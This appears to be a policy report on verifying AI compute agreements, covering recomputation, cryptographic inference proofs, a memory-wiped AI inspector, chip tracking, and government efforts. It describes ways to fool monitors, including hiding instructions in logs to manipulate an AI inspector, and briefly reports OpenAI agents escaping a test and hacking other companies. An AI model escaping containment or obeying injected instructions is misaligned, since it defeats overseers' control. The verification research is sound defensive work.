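A stricter version would make a chip stop working unless the verifier regularly renewed its licence. This would also disable chips at secret sites, because they could not get renewals. But it would give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down data centres, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

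### Recomputation

Recomputation means re-running a random sample of declared work to see whether the results match the record. It could work as follows:

1. The facility records each job's model, input, settings and output.
2. It immediately gives the verifier a hash of each record, so that it can't change the record later.
3. The verifier chooses some of the records at random.
4. A small cluster of computers that both sides trust re-runs those jobs, preferably inside the facility.
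5. The cluster tells the verifier only whether the results match.

If the owner uses some of its chips for training and claims that they were answering questions, it needs plausible answers for the records. If it generates them with a smaller model to save compute, the trusted cluster will get different answers when it re-runs the job with the approved model.

#### The sampling arithmetic

The verifier doesn't have to re-run very much. If a share f of the records is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks will catch at least one with a probability of about 95%.

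| Share of records that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the facility. Three hundred checks work as well on a billion records as on a hundred thousand, so recomputation could be affordable even at the largest data centres.

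However, 1% of a large facility's computing is a lot. In a facility with 100,000 chips, it could be the work of 1,000 chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about 116 days at the speed assumed above. The verifier can make such cheating harder to hide by repeating the inspection. If the owner cheated at a steady 1%, the chance that three monthly rounds of 300 checks would all miss the cheating is only about 0.01%.

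#### What the arithmetic assumes

The records have to be complete, because an owner that trains a model and records nothing creates no false record for the verifier to find. Baker and colleagues would therefore use power meters or other sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips could have done. This is difficult because the verifier has to know how efficiently the facility can work. If the facility can finish the declared jobs in 80% of the time the verifier expects, the owner can use the other 20% for undeclared work. The owner could also save time by copying an earlier answer instead of recomputing it, and the copied answer would pass the check.

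The verifier also has to choose records at random, in a way the owner cannot predict, and should do so only after receiving the hashes. Large jobs should have a higher chance of selection because f is a share of the records, and an owner could otherwise hide a huge training run in a handful of them.

Finally, the comparison has to be reliable, which is difficult because computers round numbers. In a common number format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting 10^16 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word a model outputs when two words are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

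One solution is to compare the model's internal calculations as well as its words. MATS, an AI safety research programme, lists a method called Activation-DiFR that reduces those calculations to short fingerprints. From two tokens of output, it could detect when someone had compressed a model to 4-bit numbers, a common way of making it cheaper to run. Given one answer from a compressed model and one from an uncompressed model, it would rate the compressed model's answer as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

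If the comparison detects only half of the false records, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of catching a facility that falsified 1% of its records, instead of 95%. False alarms could be worse, because even a low rate adds up over hundreds of checks. If 1% of honest records fail to match, an honest facility has the same 95% chance of failing at least one of its 300 checks, so the verifier would have to count the failures or investigate each one.

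The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the system but reports no results. Until the company publishes measurements, nobody outside the project can tell how often the pilot misses a false record or raises a false alarm. Amodo is also working on power analysis, memory wiping and ways to hash network traffic.

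### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the verifier check a calculation without repeating it. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements.

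The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights. After the model answers a question, the provider generates a zkSNARK, a proof that the calculation used those weights and followed the correct steps. The proof doesn't reveal the weights, and it can be quick to check even when the original calculation was very large. The check fails if the answer came from a different model.

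Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

| What was measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving, on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
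| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, then enough for about 16 million requests |
| Extra computing | About 72 times normal across the tests, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

Ticong noted in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the last comparison is with the time a chip needs to read a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more chip time per token than reading a prompt, so the multiple would probably be lower for a whole conversation.

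FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. It would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that a system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to do this with the same model. A company called Attestable claims 53–77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code.

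Even an overhead of 94 times normal could be acceptable if the verifier asked for proofs of only a random sample of requests. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes after the preparation. An ordinary computer could check the proofs in about an hour and a half.

The prototype's other limits would be harder to avoid. It handles only 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations use, and works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It also proves the behaviour of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ticong reported that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched that version's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs its model or accept a looser check.

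There are also security problems. The time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs all match.

Under the sample rule, a FlashProve proof would show that an approved model produced a reply, but not what the chip did afterwards. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model could pass an earlier kind of inference proof with little computation, so a valid proof may be poor evidence of how much computing took place.

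Identifying which model is running may still be the most practical place to start. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, described this as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could confirm that a company is running the version that passed its safety tests, and the company could find out whether an intruder had replaced its model.

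### An AI inspector that forgets

A human inspector who read a facility's code and logs could judge things that a meter can't measure, such as whether a million questions were really preparation for training a new model. But the inspector would leave knowing the owner's secrets. An AI inspector could read the same material and then have its memory wiped.

Both sides would agree on a model and examine it in advance. They would load it onto a sealed computer inside the facility, with no outside connection, and give it the records. The model would answer yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether the records showed any training. Both sides would see the answer and then erase the computer.

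Limiting the answers a test can give protects the owner, as Baker and colleagues point out for confidential tests in general. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a password.

The owner also needs to know that the erasure worked. One technique is to fill the computer's entire memory with random data and then request results that it can produce only if it still holds all of that data. Correct results show that the memory has no room for anything else. The method fails if the computer has hidden storage, so both sides would have to inspect the hardware.

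The bigger difficulty is trusting the inspector's judgement. Its developer could have trained it to favour one side, and the owner could hide instructions in the logs to manipulate it, much as attackers hijack AI agents through web pages. It could also simply be wrong, and nobody could ask it to explain its reasoning after the wipe. It can only judge the records it gets, so the verifier would still need recomputation or attestation to show that they were genuine. The idea is still a proposal and has less evidence behind it than metering or cryptographic proofs.

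### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

All these methods fail if the owner trains its model on chips the verifier doesn't know about. A verifier could start with the factories, since few companies can make advanced AI chips. It would record each chip's serial number, track its sales and repairs, and compare the total recorded with the number in declared facilities. Seals, cameras and surprise visits could show whether anyone had removed a chip since the last count.

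The count has to be very accurate. If 1% of five million recorded chips were missing, those 50,000 chips would be enough to train a very large model. The verifier would also have to trace chips that left the factory before the records began.

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. Repeating the test from several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

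Relaying the signal adds delay, so an owner can make a chip look further away but not closer. The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's key and uses it on a computer in the approved place. Even when the check works, it usually can't distinguish between nearby buildings, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Analysts can search satellite images for the power lines, cooling equipment and construction work of a large data centre. The images are less useful for finding a small site, or one inside an existing factory. A thousand chips might need only one or two megawatts, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings use. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

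Intelligence agencies can look for secret sites by intercepting messages, recruiting sources or breaking into computers. A government can do this without the other side's permission, but may be unable to share its evidence without exposing its source.

Whistle-blowers could reveal a secret site or false records at a declared one. If 100 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 33%. These chances wouldn't be independent, because a government could choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on how well people can lie.

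### How the methods combine

Baker and colleagues group most of these methods into six layers and say that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Recomputation belongs mainly to the analogue-sensor layer, because the sensors measure how much work the chips did and recomputation checks what the work was.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Clearest view of what a chip does | Owners may break them, and flawed chips may need replacing |
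| Network taps | Some could work with existing chips | Analysing the traffic is an unsolved problem |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Could work with existing chips | Need trusted computers and better estimates of how much work a facility can do |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Simple and almost ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
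| National intelligence | A country may be able to act alone | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

Combining layers of verification helps because one layer may catch cheating that another misses. Under the sample rule, an owner might hide LoRA training from a power meter by mixing it with ordinary inference. The owner would then need false inference records to account for the extra time, and the verifier could expose those records by recomputing a random sample. If the owner kept no records of that time, the declared work would fall short of what the verifier expected. To move the training to a secret site, the owner would need chips the verifier hadn't counted and staff who stayed quiet.

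If three independent layers each had a 20% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But the real chance of a miss could be much higher, since the layers aren't fully independent. Taps and sensors both rely on trusted computers and sealed equipment, and one corrupt technician might have access to all of it. Every layer is also less reliable if the list of declared chips is wrong.

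In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that owners would probably be able to get around the layers based on chips, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. Whistle-blower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Work in 2026 has improved the evidence for metering and proofs but hasn't tested a complete system at the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind. The power studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson each used a single H200 that Amodo hosted, and the facility-wide study used simulated data.

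Testing against a skilled opponent will matter as much as adding more chips, since researchers found most of the known weaknesses by trying to cheat. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing is running such tests on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

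## What work on compute verification have governments begun?

Governments have publicly begun very little work on compute verification. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5–10 million, on technical research into verifying international agreements on AI. He counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. UK AISI's budget for this year alone is at least four times his highest estimate.

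Milton runs Amodo, the company building the pilot with network taps, so he has an interest in making the field look neglected, and he admits that he is "talking our own book". He is also well placed to know who works in the field, though he couldn't have counted secret projects.

### The institutes

The UK AI Security Institute's published research agenda doesn't include compute verification and gives no reason for leaving it out. The institute calls the agenda a snapshot of its priorities and doesn't publish all its work, so it could be studying the subject privately.

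UK AISI's closest public work to compute verification is its confidential-testing pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot used the kind of secure chips that a verifier could also use, but its purpose was to test a model. In July 2026 the institute advertised a security engineering job, but on a team that protects its own staff, models and data. A month later Milton was still urging the institute to set up a verification team, and it doesn't seem to have announced one since.

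Australia has verification experts in its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which handles the country's obligations under nuclear and chemical weapons agreements and develops new verification techniques with universities and national laboratories. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) noted that the Australian AI Safety Institute had no explicit mandate for verification and no connection to that office.

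In the United States, the closest equivalent is the House Appropriations Committee's proposal for NIST grants on chip security and location. The grants would deal more with where chips are than with what they do, and NIST can't count on the money until Congress passes a spending bill.

The evidence about the institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore and elsewhere is less certain. The International Network's three rounds of joint testing all examined models. Milton suggested that UK AISI review existing verification projects and publish a paper on them, which he thought would be the first public paper of its kind with any government collaborator. If he is right, no other institute had published one by August, but he runs a small company and could easily have missed one.

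### Research agencies

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky research, has two programmes on related subjects. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. It asked for tools that would help AI agents negotiate with each other and check that the other side is keeping to the agreement.

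The call also sought "cyber-physical trust primitives", meaning basic tools that link trust in software to something physical. A tamper-proof sensor might qualify, and a verifier could use one in a data centre. But ARIA wanted these tools for AI agents, so any benefit to compute verification would be a by-product.

The other programme aims to make software safer with mathematical proofs. In May 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited proposals on cybersecurity. Better proofs could help engineers build verification software that is harder to hack, but they wouldn't reveal whether an owner was secretly training a model.

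According to Amodo, a government-funded red team is attacking Lucid Computing's verification system to test it. American defence and intelligence agencies may also be doing more work on verification than outsiders know, since they have good reason to want to monitor another country's chips and would gain little by announcing it.

### The UN brief

In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, published a short assessment called *Verification of Frontier AI*. It argues that outsiders can't yet reliably verify what happens inside a model, but could verify some facts about the computing a developer used for it, such as how much and where.

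The board chose compute because frontier AI needs a lot of it and the chips fill large buildings that are hard to hide. Officials can count and withhold chips, which they can't do with an algorithm that anyone can copy. They would also have few companies to deal with. The board estimated that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The brief describes a reporting system that governments could introduce without new hardware. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that the developer had given notice before allowing it to use the chips. At first, the system would apply only to large training runs.

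This could work for a developer that rents its chips from an unrelated company. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be checking its own notification. The board also warned that developers could rent computing power in a country outside the system.

The scientists were much less sure about building verification into chips. The most optimistic experts thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. Even tens of millions of dollars is probably more than the world has spent on AI verification so far.

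The brief gives the scientists' own views and doesn't commit the UN to anything. Mauricio Baker, lead author of RAND's paper on verification, took part in the expert discussion that informed the brief, so the two documents aren't independent evidence that the idea would work.

### Europe's compute threshold

The EU already has a rule based on compute. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk across the EU. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative.

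Guidelines that the Commission published in 2025 let developers estimate their compute in two ways. The first is based on the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × maximum speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 60 days on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, the training takes about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or twice the threshold. If the developer claims the chips ran at only 19%, the calculated total falls just below the threshold. An official who knew how many chips the developer had used, and for how long, could still wrongly conclude that the training was below the threshold.

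The second method estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, with two to run the token through the model and four to work out how to improve the model. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations. An official with access to the finished model could count its parameters, but would have to rely on the company's records for the number of tokens.

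The rule therefore depends on self-reporting, although the EU AI Office can demand documents and the Commission can fine a company that lies. This is probably good enough for the rule's present purpose, because the leading developers' models are well known and nobody seriously doubts that they are above the threshold. Verifying a pacing agreement would be much harder, because it would require detecting training that a company or government was trying to hide.

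The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that American and Chinese rules also relied on self-reporting, which it said couldn't replace outside checks. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The proposed FRONTIER Act would again require reports above that threshold.

### Tracking exported chips

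American lawmakers are closer to requiring technical checks on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. By November 2026, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

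The act would make the Commerce Department require a way of detecting whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The department could choose from several methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends to show its location. These methods differ a lot in how much an official has to take on trust:

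| Rule | What an official learns | What the official relies on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | How much computing went into a model | The developer's own estimate |
| Chip Security Act, company statements | Where the company says its chips are | The company's word |
| Chip Security Act, inspections | Whether the chips were there on the day | A physical count |
| Chip Security Act, location signals | Roughly where each chip is | Technical proof, if nobody has stolen the chip's secret key |

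Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version counted "periodic" inspections as sufficient, so an owner who knew when inspectors were coming could bring missing chips back for the day. It also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections is a good one. The department could fix this by making the visits random, which the word "periodic" doesn't seem to rule out.

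In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America reported that they put nothing in writing.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. Smugglers would presumably try to fake the location, so the software's value depends on how hard that is.

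Even perfect location tracking wouldn't show who was using a chip or how, which is already a practical problem for American export controls. Eastland reported that in November the Commerce Department took a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using powerful clusters of chips in other countries. To enforce such a rule, officials would have to find out who was using the chips, and perhaps whether they were training a model.

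### The US–China dialogue

An agreement to slow AI development would probably need both the United States and China. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026 and were due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The American and Chinese announcements were almost identical, except that the American one called AI "Super Intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying that they would use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions verification.

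Compute verification wasn't among the American aims for the November talks in Shenzhen either. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep humans in control, and set up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Of these aims, the one on testing is closest to the institutes' existing work.

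After the talks, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Compute verification would help little in checking this promise. A power meter might show that a military computer was running a model, but not whether an officer had thought about the answer before acting on it.

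Trump also said during the trip that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An agreement on pacing would need both limits and a way to check them, and he currently seems unwilling to accept limits.

There is less public evidence about China's position. An unsigned Free Times article, *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*, says without citing a source that China distrusts Western verification technology. Its example is the rebuke Nvidia received in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. It also says, again without citing a source, that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support a treaty.

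China would have good reason to object to the kind of tracking in the Chip Security Act. The American government would choose the method and receive the results, and the purpose would be to keep chips out of China. A Chinese buyer would also have to worry that a chip able to report its location might contain hidden features.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended that, under an agreement between rivals, several countries inspect the hardware and software for backdoors. It also suggested that the parties build and guard neutral data centres together. Either measure would give China a role in verification, which the Chip Security Act does not. But if Chinese officials come to see all verification technology as a tool of American export controls, they may be less willing to accept it, even when their own engineers can inspect it.

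## Should AI safety institutes work on compute verification?

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development down. Governments have done little about it so far, and several writers now want AI safety institutes to take on part of the work. Their argument goes like this:

1. Governments may need to limit some kinds of AI development.
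2. Rival companies and countries won't accept limits unless they can check that the others are complying.
3. The tools for checking take years to develop, so somebody has to start before anyone needs them.
4. Companies and intelligence agencies won't produce tools that everyone trusts.
5. AI safety institutes understand AI, work with its developers and have ties to security agencies, so they are well placed to help.

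The third step has the best evidence. The first depends on how AI develops, which nobody can know yet, and the fifth applies more to some institutes than to others.

### Will governments need limits?

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. It had 1,224 signatures within a day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

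The signatories think AI companies may soon automate AI research. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* quotes their warning that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they didn't ask for an immediate one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same after the break-in.

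The Institute for Progress, which also wants a larger US CAISI, examined the letter's reasoning in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues). It found some evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their research, including a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI's abilities, and the institute found the dangers of automated research much harder to measure. It isn't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

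That is enough to support the first step, which is only that governments may need limits. They might still never agree on any. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Public opinion could eventually change this, since 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is too slow.

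A small programme can be worth its cost even if an agreement is unlikely. Suppose spending £10 million on verification has a 2% chance of replacing a crude agreement that forces data centres to close with one that lets them keep doing permitted work. On average, the programme breaks even if the better agreement is worth £500 million more. The 2% is only an illustration, but £500 million isn't much in this industry. A single large, highly secure data centre would cost $277–345 million, according to a RAND estimate cited by the Institute for Progress.

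Some of the tools would be useful without any agreement, such as proofs of which model a company is running. A meter that detects secret training has fewer uses if no one has agreed not to train, so an institute worried about wasting money could start with the proofs.

### Would rivals insist on checks?

Better safety research may not make a race much safer. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) explains that competing developers trade safety against performance. If a new technique halved the risk from a model of a given ability, a developer that feared its rivals might use the improvement to release a stronger model sooner, and run nearly as much risk as before. A developer that could confirm its rivals were holding back would find it easier to keep the extra safety.

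At the World Economic Forum, Amodei said he would like a slower pace but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. He thought it would be "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. Tom Milton, who runs the verification company Amodo, quotes him in an essay.

The second step is weaker within one country. The Institute for Progress thinks the US could probably enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, although this might put those companies behind Chinese competitors. Milton says a slowdown by the US, or even by one American developer, could considerably reduce the speed of AI development.

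Governments also have cruder ways to check on each other, including inspectors and satellites. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. He says he isn't an expert, but the Institute for Progress reached a similar conclusion. If they are right, the tools would mainly make an agreement less costly, which would also make governments more willing to sign one.

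No verification tool can make rivals want an agreement. Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, that a country has little reason to let others monitor it if it expects a small lead in AI to become lasting dominance. He examines a more modest deal in which the US and China would have to declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, with less risk of being taken by surprise.

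Some of the limits people want would be almost impossible to check. The Institute for Progress proposes restricting automated AI research once it passes an agreed level of risk, and moving people and chips to safety research or useful products. A power meter might show that a chip was training a model, but not whether the training was meant to make the model safer. The think tank concedes that it may never be possible to verify compliance with a rule that allows reinforcement learning only for safety.

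Before spending much on equipment, an institute should therefore work out which rules could be verified. Diplomats would need the answer early, and finding it costs little compared with a cluster of chips.

### Do the tools need an early start?

Very few people work on technical verification. Milton estimates about 15 full-time engineers, while the Institute for Progress wrote that barely 50 people work on it "by some optimistic measures". They probably counted different groups, since the larger number may include part-time researchers. Milton also commented on the institute's report, so the two estimates may not be independent.

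The unsigned Free Times article describes Lucid Computing alone as "50-strong", which is harder to reconcile with these numbers. Most of the start-up's staff may do other work, or the number may be wrong. But even 50 people would be only about half as many as UK AISI employs. Milton also wrote in August that fewer than three projects in the world had more than five full-time staff.

Researchers working on compute verification need expensive hardware. According to the Institute for Progress, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions, which is too much for most university laboratories.

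The history of nuclear arms control also supports an early start, though some of the precedents are imperfect. The Institute for Progress cites Project Vela, which it describes as an American project to verify Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Vela is a better example of starting early than this description suggests, because the Pentagon's research agency began it in 1959, four years before the treaty. But Vela mostly gave the US ways to watch other countries without their help, whereas a power meter or network tap inside a Chinese data centre would need China's consent.

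After four years of research, seismographs still could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Seismologists could not say which number was right, because that depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty both governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

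Milton prefers the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each country's test site. He calls it key to the development and adoption of nuclear verification technology, which is broadly fair. The two countries signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974 but didn't ratify it until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. However, they had agreed on the limit 14 years before the experiment, whereas joint experiments on AI would have to begin without any agreed limit.

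His other example is closer to what an institute could do alone. Between 1988 and 1990, he writes, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The exercises were practice for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments were still negotiating, and Britain needed no treaty or foreign partner to start them. The finished treaty lets a country cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns. But in the convention's first 25 years, no government requested one of the surprise inspections Britain had practised, so successful practice doesn't guarantee that governments will use a method.

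### Who else could build them?

Companies are already developing tools that customers might pay for, such as Anthropic's FlashProve, but they have less reason to build equipment whose main purpose is to restrict them. The Institute for Progress thinks most verification technology is too far from profitable for industry to develop it alone, and no organisation has the job of making sure it will be ready.

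A separate difficulty is that OpenAI would probably be reluctant to trust a checking system that Anthropic had built and controlled, and a Chinese company would probably be even more reluctant. Publishing the designs would help, but someone with no stake in the result would still have to test them.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without permission, but the Chinese government would distrust a compute meter designed by the NSA. The agencies could still help in an important way by attacking other people's designs, because no start-up can imitate a well-funded state trying to cheat.

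Charities might pay for much of the research. The Institute for Progress says philanthropists could run its proposed consortium without any government, although it expects government involvement to be crucial. Officials know which facts a treaty would have to establish, and they may be able to persuade rival developers to cooperate. The argument for involving government is therefore stronger for testing the tools and choosing what they should measure than for inventing them.

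### US CAISI as leader of a consortium

The Institute for Progress wants US CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium together. Members would agree on what they need to verify and by when, give grants to technical teams, and share clusters on which engineers could test, tamper with and break prototypes. AI companies and cloud providers would supply much of the hardware.

The consortium would also offer prizes. The simpler ones would go to anyone who solved a clearly defined problem, such as detecting training from power data when the owner is trying to disguise it. The think tank cites the ZPrize competitions, which awarded more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs. Average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times.

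A larger competition would give each team a small cluster, using less than a megawatt of power, and have the teams make mock agreements with each other, such as one that allows inference but bans training. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. UK AISI and US CAISI could both enter. The competition would find weaknesses that ordinary research misses, although the think tank admits that it wouldn't match an attack by a major power.

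Finally, the consortium would build a pilot data centre to find out whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost. RAND estimates that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million. This gives a rough idea of the price, but that facility would be designed to prevent theft rather than to allow verification. These aims can conflict, because verification equipment may give thieves another way in.

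US CAISI is too small to lead all of this now. Moving ten people to verification would take about a third of its estimated staff, and the centre already has more tests to do than it can easily manage. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the centre, calls for public, standardised tools for testing AI systems. His proposal would need many of the same people.

Running the prizes would be more realistic, because American law allows a private non-profit to administer a federal agency's prize competition and help pay for it. A small team at the centre could write the rules and judge the entries. A bigger role should wait until Congress provides more money.

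American leadership could also make other countries trust the tools less. The think tank acknowledges this in a footnote but thinks speed matters more than international support. That may be a mistake with China, whose participation is the main reason to build many of these tools. The report's last recommendation would help, because it would have the ten members of the International Network work on verification with non-member countries that have similar institutes, including China. Chinese engineers could then help choose the design.

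### A British team for £10 million

Milton wants UK AISI to set up a verification team and thinks even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. His company, Amodo, could benefit, because he suggests that the institute first work with existing projects and later give grants to organisations in the field. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but UK AISI should open any grants to competitors and let people with no connection to Amodo choose the winners.

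Under his plan, UK AISI would start with inexpensive work: reviewing pilots such as Amodo's in Sheffield, trying to disguise training as inference, and asking Anthropic and OpenAI which verification projects they most want completed. It would then offer grants, perhaps jointly with Britain's research agency ARIA, and set up a permanent team. By 2027 it would host joint experiments with other governments and companies, possibly in Britain's AI Growth Zones, which the government has chosen for new data centres.

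£10 million would pay for a useful start on compute verification, but not for a complete system ready for a treaty. Ten people on the institute's top ordinary salary of £145,000 would cost about £4.4 million over three years, before pensions and other employment costs. Two racks of advanced chips would cost about £4.5 million at October's exchange rate, leaving roughly £1 million for grants. The institute could save money by using Britain's public supercomputers or borrowing hardware from developers.

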